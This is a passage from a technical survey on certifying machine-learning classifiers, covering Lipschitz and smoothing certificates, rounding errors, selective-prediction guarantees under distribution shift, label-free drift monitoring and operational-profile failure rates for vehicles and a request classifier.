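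Because the constant is precomputed, the check uses an upper bound on the network's steepness anywhere, even if the network is much less steep around this stop sign. For the CIFAR-10 network, the computed constant was 15.8. Leino and colleagues found no slope steeper than 11.0 anywhere, and the steepest slopes near test images averaged 3.7. An overestimate shortens every radius. Using 11.0 instead would have raised the share of images both classified correctly and certified from 58% to about 64%, but the check would no longer have been sound, because the search might have missed a steeper place.

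In principle, a classifier can use its global constant without certifying fewer images. Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier's local constants suffice to certify some finite set of images, another classifier exists that gives those images the same labels and certifies them all with its global constant. They prove this by constructing a function whose score rises evenly with distance from the boundary between labels, but they do not show that training will find such a function.

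### What a certified answer rules out

Mangal and colleagues state the benefit of running the check in use as a short theorem. Write F^⊥ for the model with the extra output ⊥, "abstain". For every input x,

$$F^{\bot}(x) \ne \bot \;\Rightarrow\; x \text{ is not an adversarial example.}$$

Suppose the camera would have recorded an image x″, but an attacker changes it by at most e, so the classifier receives x instead. If the car certifies x, the classifier gives every image within distance e of x the same label as x. Distance is the same in both directions, so x″ is one of those images. The attack therefore hasn't changed the label, and the car can establish this without access to x″.

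The theorem for test sets required the original images to come from the test distribution and images with different correct labels to be well apart. This theorem requires neither, so it also holds at night, in fog and with a new camera. Driving conditions affect how often the car gets an answer. At the rates assumed earlier for a car that does half its driving after dark, the classifier would correctly label and certify 55% of images. It would abstain on some of the other 45% and certify a wrong label on the rest.

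Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) discuss these certified mistakes in *Position* and argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. They point out that a certificate sets a minimum distance to the nearest input with a different label, but both labels may be wrong. An attacked image can also have a certificate, so they conclude that having one gives no information about whether somebody has attacked the input.

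This is consistent with the theorem, because the two results concern different attackers and different standards of success. With e = 0.14, an attacker who moves a stop-sign image by 0.10 cannot get a changed label past the check, but one who moves it by 0.50 may reach a point where "speed limit 80" leads by a wide margin, and the car will certify that answer. The theorem assumes an attacker limited to distance e, and it compares the answer with the one the original image would have received, whether or not that was correct. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant against such an attacker, but they object that nobody in the car knows whether an attacker is within that limit.

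The limit is also strict, especially for an attacker who may change every colour value slightly. Cullen and colleagues give a general rule for converting a certificate from one measure of distance to another. By this rule, a Euclidean radius of 0.14 guarantees protection only if no single value changes by more than 0.14/√3072, or about 0.0025. That is less than one step on the 256-step scale of an image file.

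They also claim that the only reliable information a certifier can act on is the absence of a certificate. Mangal and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that a failed check guarantees nothing. Measurements in Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) support Mangal and colleagues. For a CIFAR-10 network, 46.1% of test images were certified at a distance of 0.141, and attacks within that distance changed the label of at least 33.4%. For the remaining 20.5%, the certifier found no proof and the attacks did not change the label, so more than a third of the refusals were unexplained. None of these images had been attacked before the certifier saw them, so a refusal is poor evidence of an attack, though it is still a good reason for caution.

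Cullen and colleagues are more convincing when they warn about what users will infer from the word "guarantee". A firm that believes its classifier is certified against attack may drop other protections, such as checks on who can alter the camera feed. They also advise developers to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, because a radius gives an attacker information about where a changed label can and cannot lie.

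### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Certified labels may be right more often than others, although a certificate does not prove that a label is right. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues tested this on ten classes of German traffic signs in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*. They accepted a label only if it was certified up to a required distance, measured by the largest change to any one input value, and gradually increased that distance. In a typical case, requiring a small distance reduced the share of images with a correct, accepted label from about 90% to 80%, and the share with a wrong, accepted label from 8% to 2%. The proportion of accepted labels that were correct rose from about 92% to 98%.

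They then repeated the test on altered images. Their measure can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer is certified to a greater distance than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means that the certificate separates the two no better than random guessing. The table shows results for a convolutional network trained on attacked images.

| Traffic-sign images | Accuracy | Chance that the correct answer outlasts the wrong one |
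|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Blurred | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Rotated by up to 30° | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Scaled by a random factor of 0.1 to 1 | 38.6% | 54.4% |

The certificates on the scaled images are as valid as the others, but they now give almost no evidence that the classifier is correct. This happens where the classifier is wrong most often and the firm most needs a warning. So when the inputs shift, the 98% figure no longer holds, although the theorem of Mangal and colleagues still does.

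The problem is worse for inputs very far from the training data, where Franco and colleagues prove that the distance a certifier will approve generally grows as the input moves further away. Their theorem concerns ReLU networks, a common type in which each unit outputs zero for a negative input and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. A straight line from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and the scores then change at constant rates along the line. Unless two labels have exactly the same rate, one label's lead over the others eventually keeps growing, and the approved distance grows with it.

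Real images do not lie that far out, because their pixel values are between 0 and 1, and Franco and colleagues call the situation in the theorem unlikely in practice. They also trained networks on all 43 classes of traffic sign and tested them on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, and on images of house numbers. If certificates indicated familiarity, traffic signs would stay certified to greater distances than the other images. For networks trained on attacked or noisy images, a sign stayed certified to a greater distance than a CIFAR-10 photograph only 55% to 60% of the time.

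One network had also trained on pictures that were not signs, to make it less confident about them. Its figure was 19%, so the certifier approved unfamiliar photographs more readily than traffic signs. Franco and colleagues take this to confirm their theorem, but it may have more to do with the extra training, which they suggest disrupted certification for the signs.

They advise installing a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs alongside the certifier, and this advice holds whatever caused the 19%. On that network, standard detectors separated signs from CIFAR-10 photographs at least 97% of the time. On the networks without the extra training, they did so only 54% to 74% of the time, so the detector also needs testing on the kinds of picture it is supposed to detect.

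### Abstentions and who causes them

The firm can count abstentions without knowing the correct label for any image. Suppose its tests suggested that the classifier would abstain on 20% of images, but the car's log for November records abstentions on 45%. The firm then knows that the images or the equipment have changed, but it cannot tell from the log whether the cause was fog, a dirty lens or human interference.

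An attacker could cause the abstentions, because the theorem protects only the answers that the classifier gives. Mangal and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit the check to make a model less useful. Someone who can alter the input can force an abstention, without causing a wrong label, by moving the image close to a decision boundary, where the check fails. A fallback then has to take over. If the car brakes hard at every abstention, or a remote operator has to examine each image, frequent abstentions are a hazard. The firm has to test the fallback at the abstention rate an attacker could cause, which may be far above the rate on its test set.

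### False certificates from rounding

The scores discussed so far were exact real numbers, but a computer rounds every score it calculates. Faulty arithmetic inside a certifier can produce false certificates, as the first section described. Murray instead examined rounding in the network being certified. The test used a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. There was some reason to expect no false certificates, since a Lipschitz check overestimates the network's steepness and this margin might absorb the rounding.

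For each of three image classifiers, Murray found 30 pairs of inputs that the network labelled differently although the certifier had ruled this out. The inputs in each pair were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart, far too small a distance to matter on the road. At the usual distances, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search through ordinary image files found no false certificate.

That changed when Murray assumed an attacker who controls the network's weights. The altered networks behaved almost the same as before in exact arithmetic, but their rounding errors were about a million times larger. The altered digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and 9,549 of the 10,000 test images still received certificates at a distance of 0.3. At least 24 of these were false. For the CIFAR-10 network, the count was 370, or 7.9% of the certificates. A firm that obtained such weights from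 a supplier would find nothing unusual in either the accuracy or the certified share.

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount even when two images are almost identical, and no constant multiplied by a tiny distance covers that. Murray therefore adds a separate allowance E to the check:

$$f_j(x) - f_i(x) > K_{ij}\,e + E.$$

E is an upper bound on the sum of the rounding error in the gap at the received image and the rounding error in the gap at any other image within distance e. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theory, but the Python program that applies it has not been verified this way. The new check rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it issued no certificates at the usual distances for the altered networks.

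With the allowance, verified robust accuracy fell from 95.4% to 95.2% for the digit classifier and from 36.0% to 17.0% for the CIFAR-10 network. The CIFAR-10 drop was larger because the allowance grows with the input's length as a vector, which is typically about 29 for CIFAR-10 images, while the distance to certify is only 0.141. Network size does not explain the drop, since a network of the same design for handwritten characters lost less than one percentage point. Running the CIFAR-10 network a second time at higher precision gives a tighter allowance and raises the figure to 27.5%, but Murray proposes this for certification before release. In 16-bit arithmetic, which developers often choose to save memory and time, the method certified no images.

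Murray compared the method with ERAN, a public verifier that also accounts for rounding but tracks the possible range of every unit in the network. In exact arithmetic, ERAN verified 41.3% of the CIFAR-10 images and Murray's method verified 36.0%, although ERAN covered a smaller set of changes to each image. In 32-bit arithmetic, ERAN's standard version verified 0.02%, and a version that Murray adjusted in its favour verified 3.0%. ERAN adds an allowance for rounding at every multiplication, and these allowances build up from layer to layer. On the digits, the adjusted version still verified slightly more images than Murray's method. Murray's method took between 2 and 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, and ERAN took between 92 and 547 on a data-centre graphics processor. Correcting for rounding therefore need not make a Lipschitz check too slow to use, though it may leave the car with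 far fewer answers.

### A quick test with an average guarantee

Many large networks have no usable Lipschitz bound, so their developers have to rely on randomised smoothing or a method that needs less computation, such as the shorter test that Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed. The developer first runs the full smoothing certifier on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. An attacker within the radius cannot change the label of an image that passes, so only the refused images can lead to a false approval. The developer then adds noise once to each refused image, looks at the network's score for the chosen label, and sets a threshold that few of these scores exceed. In use, the system adds noise once to the incoming image and approves the label if its score is above the threshold.

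The guarantee limits how often an attack changes a label and the changed label still passes the test. This rate is an average over future images, the noise and the possible choices of calibration images, so it can be higher for a particular class of sign. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, there is a trade-off between speed, coverage and the strength of the guarantee. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the networks differ in design.

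| Method | Network runs per image | Correct and approved | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 2,000 | 56.1% | For each image, with high probability |
| Shorter test, 5% limit | 51 | 48.5% | On average over future images |
| Largest LipNeXt network | 1 | 41.2% | For each image, in exact arithmetic |

The average guarantee again depends on the assumption that the theorem of Mangal and colleagues had removed. Suppose one calibration image in ten shows a night scene, and that under attack the test falsely approves 3% of day images and 23% of night images. The average is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23%, or 5%, which meets the firm's limit. If half the driving is at night, the average rises to 13%, even though the network, the threshold and the attacker's strength are the same.

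Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and suggest recalibrating on a few recent unlabelled images, running the full certifier only on those. This takes little compute, but the firm must first notice the change and gather the images, and until it recalibrates, the 5% limit applies only to the previous season's driving. They also describe a combined system that runs the full certifier on any image the quick test does not approve. It approved 72.4% of the ImageNet images and ran the network 829 times per image. Approvals from the quick test still carry only the average guarantee.

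### Rechecking a controller's certificate

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) apply run-time certification to control in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. A controller chooses actions, such as how hard to brake, and its safety depends on where a sequence of actions leads. Engineers can prove safety with a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state of the system. For the delivery car, a state might be its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. B must be negative in every unsafe state, and the controller must never take the car from a state where B is zero or more to one where it is negative. If both conditions hold everywhere, a car that starts with B at zero or more can never reach an unsafe state.

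When B is a neural network trained on examples, somebody has to verify these conditions over all possible states, and the computation soon becomes too large. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu's monitor verifies them only over the states the system could reach within a short time, and repeats this as the system moves. It needs no access to the controller's workings. For a car travelling at 10 metres a second and a lookahead of one second, the monitor would examine roughly the next 10 metres of driving instead of every combination of speed and distance.

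As with the image classifier, the proof concerns the neighbourhood of the present input, so it requires no assumption about how often each situation occurs. A failed check can expose a faulty barrier function before the car reaches the states where the function fails. A successful check covers only the lookahead period and depends on a correct estimate of which states the car can reach in that time. If the engineers estimated braking distance on dry asphalt, the car could slide on an icy road out of the region the monitor has just checked.

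## A request classifier whose certified precision meets different traffic

Developers can also certify an error rate before release. If a system answers only when its answer seems reliable, they can prove, with high probability, that at most 10% of its answers will be wrong. This guarantee covers inputs from a particular source, rather than inputs within a certain distance of a given input, so it depends on the deployed inputs coming from that source. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) certified a classifier of requests to a digital assistant in this way and then changed the requests.

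The requests come from a public dataset, CLINC150, which Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) describe in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. It contains 22,500 requests for 150 supported tasks, such as moving money between accounts or checking the rewards on a credit card. Another 1,200 are out of scope, meaning that a user might reasonably make them but the assistant has no matching task. Many of these closely resemble supported requests. For example, the assistant can text the user's mother but can't create a contact for her. If a classifier mistakes an out-of-scope request for a supported one, the assistant performs a task the user didn't request. In the 2019 tests, the best classifier got about 97% of supported requests right, but no method recognised more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones.

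### Certifying a threshold

Selective prediction means abstaining when a prediction looks unreliable. The classifier computes a score s(x) for how far its label can be trusted, and it answers only if the score reaches a threshold t. Coverage is the share of requests it answers, and precision is the share of those answers that are right. The certificate limits the selective error, which is one minus the precision:

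$$R(t) = P\big(\text{wrong label} \mid s(X) \ge t\big).$$

To certify a threshold for a precision of 90%, the developer needs labelled requests that played no part in training or in choosing the candidate thresholds. Suppose the classifier answers n of them and gets E wrong. The threshold passes if

$$P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\,0.10) \le E\big) \le \gamma,$$

where Bin(n, 0.10) is the number of errors in n answers that each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and γ is the accepted risk of a false certificate. In other words, E must be so small that an error rate of 10% or more would rarely produce it. With γ = 0.05 and 179 answers, 11 errors pass. Twelve fail, although 12 errors are only 6.7% of the answers.

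A developer who tested fifty thresholds and kept the most convenient one that passed would have fifty chances to get a false certificate by luck. Priye and colleagues therefore fix the order of the tests in advance. They start with a strict threshold, lower it step by step until a test fails, and keep the last threshold that passed. The certificate can be false only if the first threshold in this order whose true error exceeds 10% passes its test, which happens with probability at most γ.

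The number of labels required depends mostly on how close the true error is to the limit. If the true error is 5%, the developer needs 179 answered requests for an 80% chance of a certificate. Fifty simultaneous guarantees, such as one for each of fifty task groups, need 450 answered requests each. If the true error is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407.

### More out-of-scope requests

In the labelled pool, 6.25% of requests were out of scope. Priye and colleagues raised the share to 30% in simulated use, running 30 repetitions for each of five trained classifiers. Precision at the old threshold fell to 0.753, below the target of 0.90. As with the night images, the group on which the classifier errs most often made up a larger share of the inputs.

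If the developer knows the new mix of requests, reweighting can correct for it. Each labelled request gets a weight equal to its group's share of requests in use divided by that group's share of the labelled pool. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,600 labelled requests are out of scope, while 30% of requests in use are out of scope. An out-of-scope request then gets a weight of 0.30/0.0625 = 4.8, and a supported request gets 0.70/0.9375 = 0.747. The table applies these weights to a lenient and a strict threshold. Every answer to an out-of-scope request counts as wrong.

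| Answered requests | Lenient, labelled pool | Lenient, reweighted | Strict, labelled pool | Strict, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, right | 1,296 | 968 | 891 | 665 |
| Supported, wrong | 54 | 40 | 9 | 7 |
| Out of scope, wrong | 60 | 288 | 10 | 48 |
| Precision | 91.9% | 74.7% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Coverage | 88.1% | 81.0% | 56.9% | 45.0% |

Before the shift, the developer would choose the lenient threshold because it passes the test and answers far more requests than the strict one. After reweighting, only the strict threshold reaches 90% precision, with about half the coverage of the lenient one.

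Even the strict threshold might not receive a certificate. The binomial test needs whole requests, so Priye and colleagues discard supported requests at random until the labelled sample has the new mix. In the example, this keeps all 100 out-of-scope requests but only about 233 of the 1,500 supported ones. At the strict threshold, the classifier answers about 150 of these 333 requests and gets about 11 wrong, but the test at γ = 0.05 allows only 8 errors. The developer would need a stricter threshold or more labels; with ten times as many labelled requests, the same error rate would pass.

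In the experiment, exact reweighting restored precision to 0.935 and left coverage at 0.455. The assistant met its target again, but it passed more than half of all requests to a fallback. A certificate for precision alone doesn't limit how many requests the system passes on. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can satisfy such a certificate by abstaining on nearly everything, and studies certificates that also guarantee a minimum coverage.

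Exact reweighting requires the true share of out-of-scope requests, and it assumes that the kinds of requests within each group haven't changed. A new advertisement might prompt users to ask for an unsupported service in words very close to those used for a supported one. The weight of 4.8 would then apply to examples that don't resemble the new requests. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, study a related method that allows for a change in the mix of inputs instead of the mix of answers. They prove that weighting the examples preserves a limit on selective risk if the right answer for each input stays the same.

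Developers usually have to estimate the weights. Priye and colleagues did so with a second classifier, trained to distinguish labelled requests from deployed ones. Precision rose only to 0.867, below the target, with a coverage of 0.687. Liu and colleagues avoid such misses by allowing for the estimation error, but their method then certifies very little. It issued a certificate in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when given the exact weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was false. When they tested the method on real data, with a shift from one collection of reading-comprehension questions to another, it did not certify any threshold.

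### The same requests with different right answers

Suppose a card company hands its rewards scheme to a partner. Customers still ask about their rewards in the same words, but the assistant's old answer is now wrong. This is a concept shift, and reweighting by inputs cannot correct for it. Every request is as common as before, so every weight is 1 and the calculation returns the old threshold.

Priye and colleagues simulated such a shift by turning a fraction of the correct, high-confidence answers into errors without changing the requests. At 5% severity, they certified a new threshold on fresh labels and obtained 0.913 precision at 0.517 coverage. At 10%, no repetition produced a certificate, and the system abstained on every request.

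A stricter threshold removes errors only if they tend to have low scores, and these errors had high ones. If a tenth of the most confident answers have become wrong, even the strictest threshold has an error rate of about 10%, which leaves no margin below the limit. A smaller margin also requires many more labels, as the jump from 450 to 13,407 shows. With a tenth of its most confident answers wrong, the card company can use fresh labels to find out that its certificate no longer holds, but to answer requests again it must change the classifier or its list of tasks.

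### Why unlabelled logs are not enough

Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers are to questions about rewards, and these answers have always been correct. If the rewards scheme stays where it is for a month, precision is 92%, and if it moves, precision is 87%. The classifier receives the same words in both cases, so its scores, its answers and the logs are identical. Any formula applied to the logs therefore gives the same estimate in both cases, and that estimate must be wrong by at least 2.5 points in one of them. Collecting more unlabelled requests does not help, because the logs would still be identical.

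*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result. In its setting, the developer knows the exact distributions of the original inputs and answers, p_s(x, y), and of the new inputs, p_t(x). Without further assumptions, the developer can determine a classifier's accuracy on the new data only if these distributions leave only one possibility for p_t(y|x), the new probability of each answer given the input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

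A visible change in the requests can have two explanations that imply different out-of-scope rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labelled requests are out of scope. Half of these are vaguely worded, compared with a tenth of the supported ones, so 140 requests are vague. The next month, 260 in every 1,000 are vague. If out-of-scope requests have become more common and each group is worded as before, 400 in 1,000 are now out of scope. If users instead word everything more vaguely, and vague and clear requests are each as likely to be out of scope as before, the figure is about 136. Weights based on answers are appropriate in the first case, and weights based on inputs in the second. Garg and colleagues construct a similar case with two bell curves, in which the two kinds of weight give different error estimates for every classifier.

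Some label-free monitoring can still be useful despite this result. Garg and colleagues propose a method that finds a confidence threshold below which the share of labelled examples equals the classifier's error rate. It then uses the share of new, unlabelled examples below that threshold to estimate the new error rate. On a wide range of image and text shifts, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, instead use disagreement between models as the warning sign. Both methods can work when harder inputs cause the errors. Neither would detect the rewards scheme's move, because confidence and disagreement are computed from the inputs alone. In the tests reported in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026),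 a pure concept shift did not change any label-free measure at all.

A change in the mix of requests is easier to notice. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared how often a language model chose each answer in a window of 50 decisions with how often it had done so before. This test needs no true labels, and it detected 95% to 99% of shifts in answer frequency. Those shifts were large, with imbalances of 10 to 1 and 100 to 1 between news topics. Detectors based on confidence or on the model's internal representation of the text missed them.

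The number of fresh labels a developer needs depends on the precision required. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return several plausible labels and must include the right one at a set rate for every class. They prove that even unlimited unlabelled inputs are not, in general, enough to find the right thresholds after an unrestricted shift. The number of labels needed per class to find each threshold to within ε grows as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it. A developer without fresh labels can always meet the required rate by returning every possible answer, but the user then learns nothing from the output.

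Very small sets of labels may be better used for something other than certification. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers, and tests whether a correction to the graders' confidence carries over from one subject area to another. A certificate with a margin of 0.05 needed at least 1,266 labelled items per area. With the 16 labels available, it rejected none of the transfers, harmful or not. Using the same 16 labels to rescale the confidence directly gave the best results of any method tested.

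### How long a monitor takes

Priye and colleagues also tested a monitor that labels 5% of the traffic and tracks two signals at 40 checkpoints. For a concept shift of 2.5%, the monitor raised an alarm within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases.

The small number of labels can explain this. If the probes are requests, 5% of 2,000 gives 100 labeled requests. With an earlier error rate of 5%, these would contain 5 errors on average before the shift and 7.5 after it. That count typically varies by about 2.2 through chance alone, almost as much as the 2.5 errors the shift adds. If all 2,000 requests had labels, the shift would add 50 errors against a chance variation of about 10, and the monitor would rarely miss it.

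Repeated checking means that an alarm must require even more errors. Two signals at 40 checkpoints give 80 opportunities for a false alarm. If the developer accepts a 5% overall risk of a false alarm and divides it equally, each check gets 0.0625%, and 100 labels must contain at least 14 errors to trigger an alarm. Sequential tests, such as those in Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead accumulate evidence so that the developer can check at any time.

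Even a single check would be slow. To detect a rise from 5% to 7.5% with 80% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs about 540 labels. At one label for every 20 requests, collecting them takes nearly 11,000 requests. If the assistant answers all of those requests, it will have given about 270 more wrong answers than it would have at the 5% rate.

One way to save labels is to let a second model judge the unlabelled answers and use the true labels to correct its bias. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error rate, in its simplest form, as

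$$\hat R = \underbrace{\text{model-judged error}}_{\text{unlabelled inputs}} + \underbrace{\big(\text{true error} - \text{model-judged error}\big)}_{\text{labelled inputs}}.$$

Suppose the second model finds errors in 4% of the unlabelled answers and 3% of the labelled ones, while people find errors in 7% of the labelled ones. The estimated error rate is 4% + (7% − 3%), or 8%. The correction in parentheses keeps the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, and a good model makes the estimate vary less.

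Zhang and colleagues gave their monitor one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. In a test on images with growing noise, the true error crossed its limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, one that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800, and one that used no labels never did. When they gave a language model harder questions, the error crossed its limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the one that used only labelled inputs did so at about step 530.

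The savings are therefore modest, and the standard settings gave these monitors a generous 25% allowance for false alarms. A stricter allowance would delay the alarms further. The method would also save little after the rewards scheme moved if the second model did not know about the move, because that model would keep approving the old answers and only the true labels would show the change.

### Thresholds that held without a guarantee

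A shift in the data can void a guarantee even when the error rate stays within its limit. Saeed and colleagues certified thresholds for an error rate of at most 10% and then tested them on shifted data. The error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests when the score was learned from several signs of uncertainty, and in 5 to 15 when the score was the model's highest probability.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report better results in *CARE*, a system that checks medical summaries written by a language model. It marks a sentence in the source document as an apparent omission if its scores for importance and for absence from the summary both reach their thresholds. Bedi and colleagues certify the two thresholds together, again by testing in a fixed order. This guarantees, with 95% confidence, that on average at most 15% of a document's true omissions remain unmarked.

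Thresholds from each of five collections, including doctor-patient conversations, radiology reports and biomedical articles, were applied to the other four. The average share of unmarked omissions was at most 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers. In the other, from discharge summaries to hospital-course records, it was 15.5%.

Bedi and colleagues attribute this to the safety margin. On their own collections, the thresholds left about 2% to 10% of omissions unmarked, so the rate could rise considerably before it reached the limit. That margin gives clinicians more to read, since the system marked 62% to 72% of all source sentences on the three collections with long documents. In the request experiment, the procedure lowered the threshold as far as the test allowed, which increased coverage but reduced the margin. The shift then made the requests that the classifier handles worst more common.

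The other half of CARE marks unsupported statements in the summary, and its measured error rate is closer to its limit. It limits the chance that a document contains any unmarked unsupported sentence, also to 15%, but only on average over possible calibration samples. On discharge summaries the measured rate was already about 13%. It rose to 17.5% when Bedi and colleagues set the threshold on short documents and tested it on long ones, where there are more chances for a mistake. The other nine tests of this kind stayed within the limit. Bedi and colleagues still advise recalibrating for every new setting, which is sound because five collections chosen by researchers cannot represent every hospital's documents.

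In a smaller check, Bedi and colleagues changed the labels instead of the documents. CARE's calibration labels came from a language model, so they asked two clinicians to label some of the same documents. For 15 doctor-patient conversations, the share of unmarked omissions was 3.3% by the model's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by the other's, which is above the 15% limit. The sample is small, but the documents and thresholds were identical in all three calculations, so the results differed only because of different judgements about what the summary should have included.

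## Underwater and ground vehicles: from local robustness to a failure rate in use

When the mix of requests changed, Priye and colleagues corrected their assistant's precision by reweighting two groups of labelled requests. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to tens of thousands of small regions of the input space, measuring the error in each with robustness tests. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method to camera images and tried it on an underwater vehicle and a ground vehicle. The method produces a single probability that a classifier will misclassify the next input it receives in use.

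### The operational profile

That probability depends on the operational profile, a software engineering term for the probability of each kind of input in use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that two people can run the same program and see different failure rates, because one often enters inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does. In a classic study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A count of faults is therefore a poor measure of reliability, and so is an average certified radius, because it isn't expressed in failures per input.

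The method divides all possible inputs into groups. Group i occurs in use with probability Op_i, and the classifier gets a share λ_i of its inputs wrong. The overall failure rate is

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i.$$

Suppose the delivery firm sorts its camera images into clear daylight, night and fog, which make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the images. The sign classifier mislabels 0.1%, 1% and 20% of them, respectively. The overall failure rate is 0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0132, or about 1.3%. Fog images account for about three quarters of the errors, although they are only 5% of the total. In winter the shares change to 50%, 30% and 20%, and the failure rate rises to about 4.4%. The firm can calculate the winter rate just by counting its winter images in each category, provided the error rate within each category stays the same.

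### Four steps from cells to a failure rate

Dividing inputs into three kinds of weather is too coarse for robustness tests, which concern small neighbourhoods. Zhao and colleagues use a finer division, which they explain using a public challenge from Siemens Mobility, a railway technology company. In the challenge, each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1 and belongs to one of two classes, which might stand for red and green traffic lights. The developer trains a network on a sample of points and must then state an upper limit on the probability that it misclassifies the next point.

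The assessor first divides the square into cells small enough that none should contain both classes. In the sample, the closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, measured by the larger of their two coordinate differences. The cells have sides of 0.004, just under that distance, so 62,500 of them fill the square.

The second step, which requires no labels, is to estimate each cell's weight, Op_i. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on every recorded point and adds the bumps together. A cell's estimated weight is the height of the total at its centre multiplied by the cell's area. Counting points would give a weight of zero to the many cells that contain none.

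Next, the assessor runs the network on random points in each cell and takes the misclassified share as the cell's error rate, λ_i. One bad point in a million adds only a millionth to this rate, whereas a certifier would refuse the whole cell if a single point in it had a different label. The assessor also compares each output with the cell's true label, so a stable but wrong answer counts as an error.

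In the fourth step, the assessor multiplies each error rate by its weight and adds up the products. Both factors are estimates with their own variances, and the variance of the total is

$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Op}_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i] + \mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]\,\mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i]\Big).$$

The upper limit at 97.5% confidence is 1.96 standard deviations above the estimate. The table shows the results for the challenge and for two more sets of artificial points.

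| Data | Error on test points | Average over cells, equal weights | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-light challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the challenge data, most errors lie near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common. The operational profile therefore raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%.

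The published upper limit for the challenge is 0.4899%, barely above the unrounded estimate of 0.4891%. Zhao and colleagues' formula gives this limit only if the 0.000004 they list as the variance is actually the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.002 and the formula gives a limit of about 0.88%. The other two data sets have the same discrepancy.

A certifier could replace the random sampling in the third step. If it proves that the network is right throughout part of a cell, the assessor can treat the rest of the cell as misclassified and still have a safe upper limit. For images, this works only if the certificate covers the entire cell, because one that falls slightly short of the cell's edge covers practically none of its volume. In a 32-by-32 colour image, a certified region 90% as wide as the cell in each of its 3,072 dimensions fills 0.9^3072 of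 the cell's volume, or about 10^−141.

### What the estimate takes for granted

The recorded points must represent the operational profile. Dong and colleagues concede that training sets often do not, because developers collect similar numbers of examples from every class so that the network learns them all. Operating logs can largely solve this problem, since the second step works with unlabelled inputs. The firm can re-estimate the weights as new images arrive and also test for sudden changes. Smoothing may still hide rare conditions. In the challenge, the bumps were 0.2 wide, or fifty cells, so a small cluster of difficult inputs would blend into its surroundings.

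All inputs in a cell must also share one true label. This relies on the separation between classes that Mangal and colleagues assumed, with the size of the gap estimated from data. The smallest distance between classes in a sample can shrink but not grow as points are added, so the estimate tends to make the cells too large. Unlabelled logs cannot reveal this error, but labelled operating data can, when inputs in the same cell have different labels. The assessor then counts the whole cell as misclassified and, if the estimated gap has changed much, divides the input space again.

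Cells without a labelled point are harder to handle because their true label is unknown. Zhao and colleagues assign each of these cells the label that the network gives most often within it. Suppose every input in a cell is green and the network calls 90% of them red. Red then becomes the "true" label, and the cell's estimated error rate is 10% instead of 90%. If the network calls all of them red, the estimated error rate is zero, even though the network is wrong on every input.

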